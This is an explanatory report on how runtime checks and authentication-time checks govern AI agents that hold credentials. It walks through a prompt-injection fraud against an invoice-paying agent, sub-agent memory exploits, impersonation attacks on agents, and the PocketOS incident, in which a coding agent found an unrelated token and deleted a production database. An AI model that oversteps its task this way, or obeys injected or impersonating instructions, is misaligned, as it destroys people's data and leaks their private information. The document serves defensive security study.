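# Runtime Mediation and Authentication-Time Checks for AI Agents That Hold Credentials

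## What is an AI agent's credential, and when can its use be checked?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. Agents read mail, query databases, edit files and prepare payments. An agent's credential is data, such as an API key or an access token, that a system accepts as proof that the agent may use that system. An organisation that gives an agent a credential can control its use in two ways. It can check who or what the agent is when the agent signs in or receives the credential (an authentication-time check). It can also place a check between the agent and the system it acts on, with the power to block or change each request (runtime mediation). The two checks have different information to work with.

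### From a model's output to an action

A language model only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the runtime, the software that hosts the model, turns that text into actions. The runtime gives the model a list of tools, and the model writes a structured request to use one, known as a tool call. The runtime executes the call and returns the result, which may affect the model's next call. The paper defines a tool invocation broadly as any model-mediated request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so looking up a calendar entry counts as well as wiring money.

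Many agents now find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the NSA (2026) describes as a simple, agreed messaging pattern for interactions between services. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, sets out the exchange. A client inside the runtime requests a list of tools from a server. The server returns each tool's name, description and schema of expected inputs. The model picks a tool, and the client sends the server a call containing the tool's name and arguments. In the specification's example, the name is "get_weather" and the argument is New York.

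Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public Model Context Protocol (MCP) repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than only look up information. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol is clearly no longer niche, although the number of downloads is not the number of users.

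Neither the tool's name nor its arguments contain a credential. The client adds that when it sends the call. So the model proposes, the runtime sends the proposal with a credential attached, and the receiving service acts on it. (An agent that can run shell commands may still be able to read the credential out of its own environment. That the model does not write the token into the call does not put the token out of the agent's reach.)

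### Authentication and authorization

Authentication and authorization are often confused. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is any entity to which a system grants permissions. The paper gives the example of an airline reservation agent who may make and cancel bookings but might not be permitted to print a list of them, even though the agent's identity is the same in both cases. The airline might withhold that permission so that a police request for a passenger list reaches the right level of management.

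Surapani and colleagues apply the distinction to AI agents. A service can establish beyond doubt which agent sent a request without establishing whether that agent may take a particular action for a particular person. They add that a model's decision to call a tool is not an authorization decision, however sensible the model's reasons look, a point with no real counterpart in the airline example. They treat models as unreliable rather than malicious, and conclude that a system should use the model's output as one input to the authorization decision.

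### Keys, tokens and workload identities

The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that a service gives to a customer. Anyone who has the string can use it, and the service cannot tell the intended agent from a thief or a hijacked copy of the agent. API keys are still common. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right.

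OAuth is the standard alternative to giving other services one's password, and Hardt (2012), in *OAuth 2.0*, defined the version in general use. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, explains that when passwords were shared, the owner could not cut off one third party without cutting off all of them, and a break-in at any of them exposed everything the password protected. In the draft's example of how OAuth works, a person wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. The person signs in at an authorization server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token.

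An access token has a lifetime and a scope, which is the set of operations it permits. It can also have an audience, which is the service that should accept it. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which, like API keys, work for anyone who holds them. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens without involving the user again.

Workload identity instead identifies a running program. Before issuing a credential, an identity authority verifies properties of the requesting process, using evidence of what software is running and where. This evidence is called attestation. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one agent configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, and that workload identity can tell them apart. But they also say that it "authenticates the container and not the content". The agent's instructions and list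 of tools can both change while the process keeps a valid certificate.

### An agent that pays invoices

In a hypothetical example, an agent in a company's accounts department reads supplier invoices from a mailbox and prepares payments. One company platform hosts both the mailbox and the payment API, so a single access token works for both. The token lasts 60 minutes and has two scopes, mail.read and payments.create. The payment API accepts at most 10 payments a minute, of up to €5,000 each. These figures are illustrative.

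Suppose the agent finds an invoice for €1,850. Simplified a little, the request that leaves the runtime looks like this:

```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_payment

{ "name": "create_payment",
  "arguments": { "supplier": "Northgate Paper",
                 "account": "DE00 1234 5678",
                 "amount_eur": 1850 } }
```

The model chose the tool and filled in the arguments. The runtime supplied the headers, including the token.

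### Four moments on one timeline

| Clock time | Moment | What happens | Where a check can sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Issuance | The agent's runtime receives the 60-minute token | The authorization server |
| 09:12 | Request | The runtime sends the €1,850 payment with the token | A service on the way, or the payment API on receipt |
| 09:12, a moment later | Effect | The payment API creates the payment | The payment API and the systems behind it |
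| 10:00 | Renewal | The token expires and the runtime exchanges its refresh token for a new one | The authorization server |

The two middle rows repeat for every invoice, the last one every hour.

At issuance, the authorization server has the client's identity, the user who approved the grant, the scopes the client requested and the service it wants to use. With workload identity, it can also have evidence about the host and process. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, compares this server to a passport office and the service that later receives the token to a bouncer. The authorization server establishes who the caller is and what someone granted them. At 09:00 the agent has not opened any invoices, so the server cannot consider the supplier, the account number or the €1,850 when it decides whether to issue the token.

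The client renews its token at the same authorization server, and no user needs to be present. The server can then check whether anyone has withdrawn the grant or disabled the client since 09:00, but it does not receive a record of what the agent did with the last token unless somebody builds that link. Even the client cannot always tell how long renewals can continue. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft from an engineer at Google, proposes new fields in the authorization server's reply that would give the expiry dates of the refresh token and of the user's authorization.

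A concrete action can first be checked when the agent makes a request. The check can examine the operation, the arguments, the time and the token, and can compare them with earlier requests if someone has kept a record. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires part of this check. Clients must attach the token to every web request, and each time the server must confirm that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for that server. An expired token gets a 401 error. A token without the necessary scope should get a 403, along with the names of the scopes that would suffice.

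The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions entirely, so each request is self-contained. It also requires the two "Mcp-" headers in the example above. According to the Model Context Protocol release post, these let an intermediate service route and authorize a call without reading its body. A tool's developer can also mark individual arguments, such as a region, to be copied into headers.

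Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and programs that talk to a server on the same machine through its standard input and output are meant to skip the protocol's authorization rules and take credentials from their environment. Where the rules apply, a server may work out the required scopes from the arguments of a call, so our payment platform could demand an extra scope above, say, €2,000. A client that acts for a user and receives a 403 for lacking that scope should then request a new token that combines its old scopes with the missing one. If the authorization server agrees, the client can retry the call with the broader token.

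A request does not include its own history. A payment request with a forged account number has the same form as one with a real number. The model may have copied the number from a genuine invoice, misread it, or taken it from a prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the check to use a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the content behind the call came from. The example request contains neither, beyond what the token implies.

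The receiving service can make the last check, using data that may not be available upstream: the account balance, the bank details on file for the supplier, and every other payment in the same minute from any caller. This service enforces the limits of 10 payments and €5,000. An MCP server can also answer a call with a request for more input, and the client then sends the call again with the answers attached. In the July release post, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, gave two uses for this: confirming the cost of a new project before creating it, and confirming a query that would delete data. Once the payment has gone out, a check can only detect the error and start recovering the money. The organisation that deploys the agent often does not run the receiving service, and must then rely on the limits the provider offers.

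### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea of checking every request dates from the early 1970s and came from a similar worry. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders from reaching the machine. Anderson assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and whom a check on entry would therefore not stop.

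It proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be drawn as a grid, with users and programs as rows, the things they might access as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The invoice agent's row would have "read" under the mailbox and "create" under payments. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

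Anderson applied these demanding conditions to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

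Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the second requirement into a principle they called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Anderson likewise assumed positive identification of all users, so in both works the check on each request depends on authentication. Saltzer and Schroeder also concluded that people should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because a remembered result becomes outdated when someone's authority changes.

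An access token is a remembered result of an authority check. At 09:00 the authorization server decided that the agent may create payments, and the token carries that decision forward for an hour. When the payment API validates the token at 09:12, it checks that request, so the system literally satisfies the principle of complete mediation. But validation confirms only that the 09:00 decision is genuine, unexpired and meant for this service. Someone has to arrange for a component to check whether the company wants this payment to this account. Saltzer and Schroeder did not think the principle absolute. They offered all their principles as warnings that call for a careful second look, and they saw that withdrawing access at once can badly disrupt a user in the middle of a task.

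Engineers usually split that component in two. The policy decision point decides whether a request is allowed, and the policy enforcement point lets the request through or stops it accordingly. The payment API can be both, as it is for its €5,000 limit. An organisation that wants its own rules can run a gateway, a separate service that applies policy to the agent's requests as they pass through it. For the invoice agent, a gateway between the runtime and the payment API could allow payments only to bank accounts already on the supplier list. It could refuse a payment at 09:12 that the token's scope and the payment API's limits both permit. Under Anderson's second requirement, the gateway would count as a reference monitor only if the agent had no other route to the payment API.

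## Why does passing an identity check not limit what the agent does next?

A successful identity check proves that a known program, or whoever held a particular key, was at the other end of the connection at that moment. That remains true even if a thief later obtains the credential or an outsider's text later directs the agent. Any limit on what happens next has to come from what the credential permits, how long it lasts, and any checks on the requests.

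### What SPIRE verifies

SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Otsuka and colleagues rate this family of standards as the most mature option for authenticating agents, so it is a fair test case.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the steps. Suppose the invoice agent runs on a rented Amazon server. An administrator first registers the program with a central SPIRE server and lists the properties that a process must have to receive the invoice agent's identity. A helper program runs on every machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it involves no AI.) When the helper starts, it fetches an identity document from Amazon and passes it to the SPIRE server, which checks with Amazon that the document is valid. If it is, the server gives the helper its own identity, sends it the registration entries for that machine, and signs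 certificates for the programs they list. The helper caches the certificates.

All of this can happen before the invoice agent requests anything. When its process makes a request, the helper identifies the calling process through the operating system, looks up that process's properties and compares them with the registered ones. If they match, the helper gives the process the certificate.

| What SPIRE can verify | Where the evidence comes from |
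|---|---|
| Which machine this is | The cloud provider, a key in a security chip, or a one-time token from the SPIRE server |
| Further facts about the machine, such as its tags | The cloud provider |
| Which user account and group the process runs under | The operating system |
| Where the program sits on the disk | The operating system |
| Which service account and namespace it has in a Kubernetes cluster | The cluster's own software on that machine |

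A thief using a laptop elsewhere would find these checks hard to pass, but nothing in the table concerns the model, its instructions, or the invoice it is reading. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes the verification as covering the infrastructure a program runs on and how the program got there.

Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority delegated by a person or organisation. SPIRE identifies the running process, but they argue that most identity-related weaknesses arise in the configured agent, where an attacker can inject instructions or abuse tools without changing the model. A company could also record a fingerprint of the agent's instructions when the process starts. This would detect edits to those instructions, but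 not new instructions injected through an email that the agent opens at 09:10.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a separate authorization service for agents, notes that SPIFFE ties an identity to a workload and OAuth token exchange ties it to a token. Neither ties it to each tool call or includes rules about the call's arguments.

### Copied credentials

A copy of a bearer token works as well as the original. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, warns that API keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. If a thief copies the invoice agent's token from a log at 09:20, the payment API will accept the thief's payments until 10:00. The 09:00 check was still correct, because the authorization server did give the token to the invoice agent, but the agent is no longer the only one using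 it.

A stolen copy of a sender-constrained token is mostly useless, because the token works only with proof that the caller holds a particular private key. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a small authorization service that ties each token to the identity of one workload, and then attacked it. A stolen token failed when the attacker replayed it from elsewhere, but worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. They expected the second result, because the tie is only as strong as the attestation behind it.

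An attacker who can steer the agent has no need to copy anything.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

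The operating system had correctly identified the program making the request, so a better identity check would have changed nothing. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It used its own authority to write its statistics and was supposed to use the customer's to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for each. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

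Here is the same thing with the invoice agent:

1. At 09:10 a fraudster emails an invoice for €4,900 in the name of Northgate Paper. The small print says that the supplier has changed banks and gives the fraudster's account number.
2. The agent opens the email, using its mail.read scope.
3. The model takes the small print as an instruction and writes a create_payment call with the new account number.
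4. The runtime attaches the token.
5. The payment API confirms that the token is genuine, unexpired, meant for this service and good for payments.create, and that the amount is under €5,000. It creates the payment.

The fraudster can email the company, as anyone can, but lacks the agent's permission to make payments. The account number corresponds to the file name that Tymshare's customer typed in, and payments.create corresponds to the compiler's permission to write in its own directory. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection similarly, as outside content borrowing the authority of the human user.

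Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. Since the customer had no capability for the billing file, they couldn't trick the compiler into writing to it.

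Part of this also applies to the invoice agent. The payment API could refuse raw account numbers and accept only references to supplier records created by the accounts staff. An email could then no longer introduce a new payee, but it could still cause the agent to pay a genuine supplier for goods nobody had ordered, because the model still decides which reference to use and when.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that anyone can close that remaining gap inside the model. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by separating its authorities, but a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable". The designer of a system with tools should assume,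 as a worst case, that the attacker has direct access to them.

David C also relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is appealingly simple, but awkward for an agent whose job is to pay bills that arrive by email. The invoice agent would lose payments.create when it opened the fraudster's message. The company would have to split the work so that the part that reads the mail can only draft a payment, and something that has not read the mail decides whether to send it.

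### Scope wider than the task

At 09:12, the agent's task is to pay €1,850 to one account, but its token permits payments of up to €5,000 to anyone. This difference can matter even without an attacker.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the security of the systems that run coding agents. One of those papers used 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs to measure how often agents given a harmless task also take actions that nobody asked for. When the researchers removed the sentence in the prompt stating what the agent was authorized to do, the rate on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent's permissions allowed every one of those extra actions, so it was the sentence in the prompt that had prevented them. Rashidi classes this as a gap between whether a system permits an action and whether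 anyone currently intends it, and finds that none of the surveyed papers on access control addresses it.

An engineer can limit an ordinary payroll program's permissions to its task by reading the code, listing every call it makes, and granting only those. Nobody can write that list for an agent that chooses its own steps. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives this as the reason identity alone is insufficient for agents. Whoever grants the permissions has to guess what the agent might need and is tempted to guess generously, because an agent that lacks a permission stops working, while one with too many appears to work well. NIST adds that agents given broad instructions may try several routes to a goal, and that even a tightly restricted agent may come across a forgotten credential and use it.

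### Changes after the check

Rashidi also sorted the 39 papers by the design fault behind the problem each one addresses. One of the four recurring faults is that authorization "is checked once and trusted forever". For example, a permission granted for one subtask remains in force after the subtask ends. An agent looks at a file or web page, then acts on it after its contents have changed. A client examines a tool's description when it discovers the tool, then trusts the tool on every later call. A user approves a plugin once, and the approval never expires.

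Rashidi presents these categories as an interpretation of the literature rather than a measurement, and a stale web page is quite different from a stale permission. The grouping is still useful because in each case the original check may have been sound.

Suppose the accounts manager suspends payments to Northgate Paper at 09:30 over a delivery dispute. The invoice agent's token does not change, so the agent can still pay Northgate at 09:45 unless the payment API or a gateway checks the list of suspended suppliers. Renewing the token at 10:00 makes no difference if the authorization server checks only scopes. A token's authority can also grow after it is issued. If the platform's engineers add a bulk-payment function under the payments.create scope that day, every outstanding token with that scope can use the function without a new token or approval.

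### Sub-agents with the parent's authority

Many agent frameworks let one agent start others and give them parts of the job. The invoice agent might start a sub-agent to extract the figures from PDF attachments. The simplest way to build this is to give the sub-agent the parent's token. The sub-agent then has the payments.create permission, which it doesn't need, and it is also the component that reads whatever outsiders send.

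Dantuluri and Sundi examined the default behavior of popular frameworks by running a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three had built-in authorization, so a hijacked agent's out-of-scope calls would go through unless the developer had added a control. None is presented as an authorization system. They judged MCP from its specification and found that it restricts each token to one server but does not narrow authority when one agent hands work to another.

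They then simulated 2,000 random delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. With a shared bearer token, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100. With a service that issued a narrower token at each hand-off and checked it on each call, the sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average. The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, and the 8,100 figure was built into the simulation because the shared token permitted every action. The more informative result is that the 1.5 average depended on the sub-task and not on the size of the environment. A company that connects its agents to twice as many systems therefore doubles the reach of a shared token without changing the reach of a narrowed one.

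A sub-agent can inherit instructions from its parent's memory as well as a credential. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) wrote working exploits against an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. They showed that malicious instructions in a parent's memory could pass to its sub-agents. Sub-agents could also use resources outside their roles, keep working from information that had become outdated since their creation, and shut down other sub-agents they had no authority over. The exploits also worked with models from five other vendors, so the fault seems to lie in the framework rather than in any particular model. In the invoice example, a poisoned email from Monday could influence a sub-agent that starts on Tuesday and never sees the email, because the instructions could pass through the parent's memory.

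An agent is also harder to switch off when it has sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running, unseen and ungoverned. It recommends passing the termination signal to the sub-agents, narrowing permissions at each delegation, and rechecking authority at every privileged action, especially after a hand-off, a delay or a retry.

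### A bound on the loss

Each of these failures ends with someone or something using a working credential to send requests the company does not want.

Let *r* be the number of requests that the service accepts per minute, *T* the number of minutes for which the credential remains valid, and *m* the largest loss that one request can cause. The service accepts at most *r* × *T* requests before the credential expires, and none of them costs more than *m*. The loss *L* therefore satisfies

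*L* ≤ *r* × *T* × *m*

For the invoice agent, the bound is 10 × 60 × €5,000 = €3 million. A fraudster who takes control at 09:12 has 48 minutes left, which lowers the bound to €2.4 million. If the accounts department pays 40 invoices a day at an average of €1,850, it pays out €74,000 on a normal day. The token therefore allows about forty times that amount in one hour.

Once the token is in use, the bound depends only on *r*, *T* and *m*, not on the strength of the identity check. Halving any one of the three halves the bound. Better attestation is still well worth having because it makes the wrong program less likely to get the token.

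The bound holds only if the three numbers match what the systems enforce, and *T* is the easiest to get wrong. The invoice agent's runtime also has a refresh token, so a hijacked agent will have its access token renewed at 10:00 like any other. *T* is therefore the time until somebody notices and withdraws the grant. If the hijack starts at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody looks until 09:00 on Monday, that is 63 hours and the formula gives €189 million, though the company's bank balance is probably a tighter limit by then. The rate *r* can also be wrong. If the payment API counts requests per token rather than per company, and the agent has obtained separate tokens for four sub-agents, those four alone can lose four times as much. The formula also leaves out the token's other scope, which lets its holder read the company's mail, and the harm from that has no obvious maximum in euros.

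None of the 600 payments behind the €3 million would break a rule. Each is under €5,000, and the agent makes no more than ten a minute. Only a check that keeps a running total would detect the problem. Surapani and colleagues name limits on the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. In this simple case, a cap of €100,000 a day across all of the agent's tokens would reduce the most it could pay out in an hour from €3 million to €100,000.

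### What identity is needed for

Runtime mediation still depends on authentication, as the reference monitor did in the 1970s. If five agents share one API key, the company cannot tell from the payment log which one paid the fraudster, and it can stop that agent only by cutting off all five. A gateway cannot apply a rule such as "the invoice agent may pay only listed suppliers" unless it can identify which requests come from the invoice agent. The per-request checks in Dantuluri and Sundi's service also failed once the attacker could impersonate a workload.

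NIST's article argues that early deployments of agents are repeating old mistakes, with people giving agents their own passwords and long-lived keys because that is the quickest way to get something working. Sharing a credential destroys accountability, which matters most in areas such as finance and health, where the parties must be able to prove who did what. As a foundation, NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It considers existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, good enough to start with now.

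The article treats identity as insufficient on its own and also recommends short-lived, tightly scoped tokens. It notes that moving to a modern authorization system does not by itself fix overly broad access. It also cautions against relying on human approval, because people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

A check at issuance can also limit use directly, if what it issues is narrow. If the authorization server issued a token good for a single payment of up to €1,850 to Northgate Paper's account on file, the bound would fall from €3 million to €1,850. But someone would have to give the server the invoice's supplier and amount before it issued the token. If the server issues a new token this way for every payment, the check at issuance has more or less become a check on each request.

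NIST treats much of this as unsettled. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public for help with a planned demonstration project. Some of their questions are about identity: what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should last for one task or longer, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue and revoke its keys. Others are about how agents use their access. They ask how an organisation can establish least privilege (no more access than the job requires) when it cannot fully predict an agent's actions, and whether authorization policies can change when an agent gains new tools. They also ask how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action or convey what it intends, and what limits the damage after a prompt injection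 has succeeded.

The agency would have had no reason to ask the second group of questions if it thought authentication was enough to limit what an agent does next. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk. The project focuses on agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. It is meant to produce a practice guide with a worked implementation.

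### An experiment in which verified identities raised the harm

In the examples so far, a service receives the agent's identity and applies rules to it. In systems with several agents, another model may also receive the identity and decide whom to trust. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model makes that decision.

In these tasks, an orchestrating model cannot change files itself and must assign the work to four sub-agents. One sub-agent has a private instruction to pursue something risky, while the other three still act in the user's interest. In one task, the user wants to free some disk space with an installed cleaning tool, but the tool's script deletes every cache directory. The orchestrator usually sees a label giving each sub-agent's model, its tier, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family.

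The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when the researchers reversed them. Because false labels had such a large effect, the researchers tried verifying the labels. Their software compared each sub-agent's provider and model with a trusted list, rejected any mismatch, and showed the orchestrator an attestation for the rest. In separate runs, they either hid the identities or blocked each change to the files until the sub-agent had made a fresh, read-only check of the evidence.

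The scores below measure the harm left at the end of a task, from 0 to 100, with higher scores worse:

| Agent framework | No intervention | Identities attested | Identities hidden | Evidence check before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 21.6 |

Attestation raised the final harm in all three frameworks. Mao and colleagues explain that it keeps the identity cue visible to the orchestrator and makes the cue more credible. The attestation correctly identified the risky sub-agent's model, but it did not cover the sub-agent's instructions, which had been tampered with. SPIRE's checks have the same gap, but here a model saw the certificate and may have read it as a recommendation.

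This result calls for some caution because this part of the study used a single orchestrator, Minimax-M3, and another language model graded the harm. The grader agreed fairly well, but not perfectly, with human experts on a sample of 96 runs. The increase of 0.2 points in OpenClaw is negligible. Hiding the identities also raised the final harm in two of the three frameworks, which suggests that the visible label was not the whole problem. Attestation did help on some other measures. In Pi, for example, the score for failing to recognise security risks fell from 23.1 to 15.1.

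The experiment also attested less than SPIRE does, only the names of a provider and a model. The finding is a reason to be careful about showing verified identities to a model that assigns work, but it is no reason to drop workload identity. A payment API that reads a workload certificate applies the same fixed rules however impressive the certificate is. A company could keep the attestations for its access rules and logs and leave them out of the orchestrator's prompt, although Mao and colleagues tested attesting identities and hiding them only as separate measures.

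## What has happened when agents held valid credentials?

The invoice agent is hypothetical, but real companies have had most of its problems, and researchers have reproduced others in the laboratory. In each case the credential was genuine, and the receiving service correctly recognised it.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a chat product from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses put its AI chatbot on their websites and connect it to other systems, such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Each connection uses an OAuth token. According to a law firm's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

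*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what the thieves did next. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they queried the Salesforce systems of numerous companies. They first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported data in bulk. One query was for up to 10,000 support cases. Google thinks they mainly wanted more credentials, because they searched the exported data for Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A token that could only read customer records might therefore have helped them get into systems it gave them no authority over, which makes it hard to put a maximum in euros on read access.

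The theft did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's platform. Each token was genuine, current and valid for the data requested, and Salesforce presumably checked this. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but this figure does not show how many were actually affected.

On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. The thieves also had refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens would not have locked them out. Customers were poorly placed to act sooner. Salesloft's notice that day asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025).

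Google later found that on 9 August the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. This is good evidence for narrow grants, because the tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, and the thieves could not use them to reach any other account at the same company.

None of this involved the chatbot's model, and an ordinary integration with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thieves.

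### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers test changes. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. That request deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

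PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Crane announced in a 27 April post that Tom's Hardware reproduced.

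Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main facts. The API authenticated the request and carried it out as it would have for any deployment script. Abdelwahab describes the API's longstanding contract as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a request that changes something. Anyone deleting the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API had no such delay until Railway added one that week.

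The two accounts disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment within a project, but that this token had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong about environments but may be right about operations, because the token limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token confined to production could perhaps still have deleted the production volume. Railway also offers OAuth with finer permissions, but designed it for third-party apps acting on a user's behalf.

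Crane says that Cursor's system prompt and the project's own instructions both warned the agent against destructive actions that the user had not requested. A sentence of that kind had kept Claude Code within its task in the experiment that Rashidi described, but the rules at PocketOS did not stop the agent from requesting the deletion. When asked to explain afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but nobody disputes that the agent made the request.

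Delinea's *Credential brokering vs. runtime authorization* (2026) uses the case to argue for checking each action, which Delinea sells a product to do. It observes that nobody stole the credential or tricked the agent. That is true, but a human contractor who searched unrelated files for a working token would be expected to explain why.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

The PocketOS agent acted without being asked, whereas *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when the wrong person asks them to act. The study used six agents set up with OpenClaw, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual machine, and the agents had email accounts, access to Discord, and unrestricted use of the command line. Over two weeks in early 2026, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.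 The paper reports 11 case studies.

A researcher who did not own the agent Ash told it that time was running out and asked for a table of all the emails it had received since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, mostly unrelated to the researcher. The researcher then asked for the text of the emails, and Ash supplied nine that were unrelated to the researcher. Ash was using its own mailbox, so the mail service had no grounds to refuse access.

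Another agent, Jarvis, managed a fictional owner's mailbox, where the team had planted private information. A person with no right to that information asked for the social security number contained in an email, and Jarvis refused. When asked to forward the whole email instead, Jarvis disclosed the number along with bank and medical details, so its refusal had depended on how the request was worded.

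The team also tested impersonation. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash compared the user ID, which does not change with the display name, and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the name. It deleted its memory and configuration files on the researcher's orders, and the researcher was able to rename it and reassign administrative access. Discord had authenticated the researcher correctly throughout, but in the new channel Ash relied on the display name, which anyone can change.

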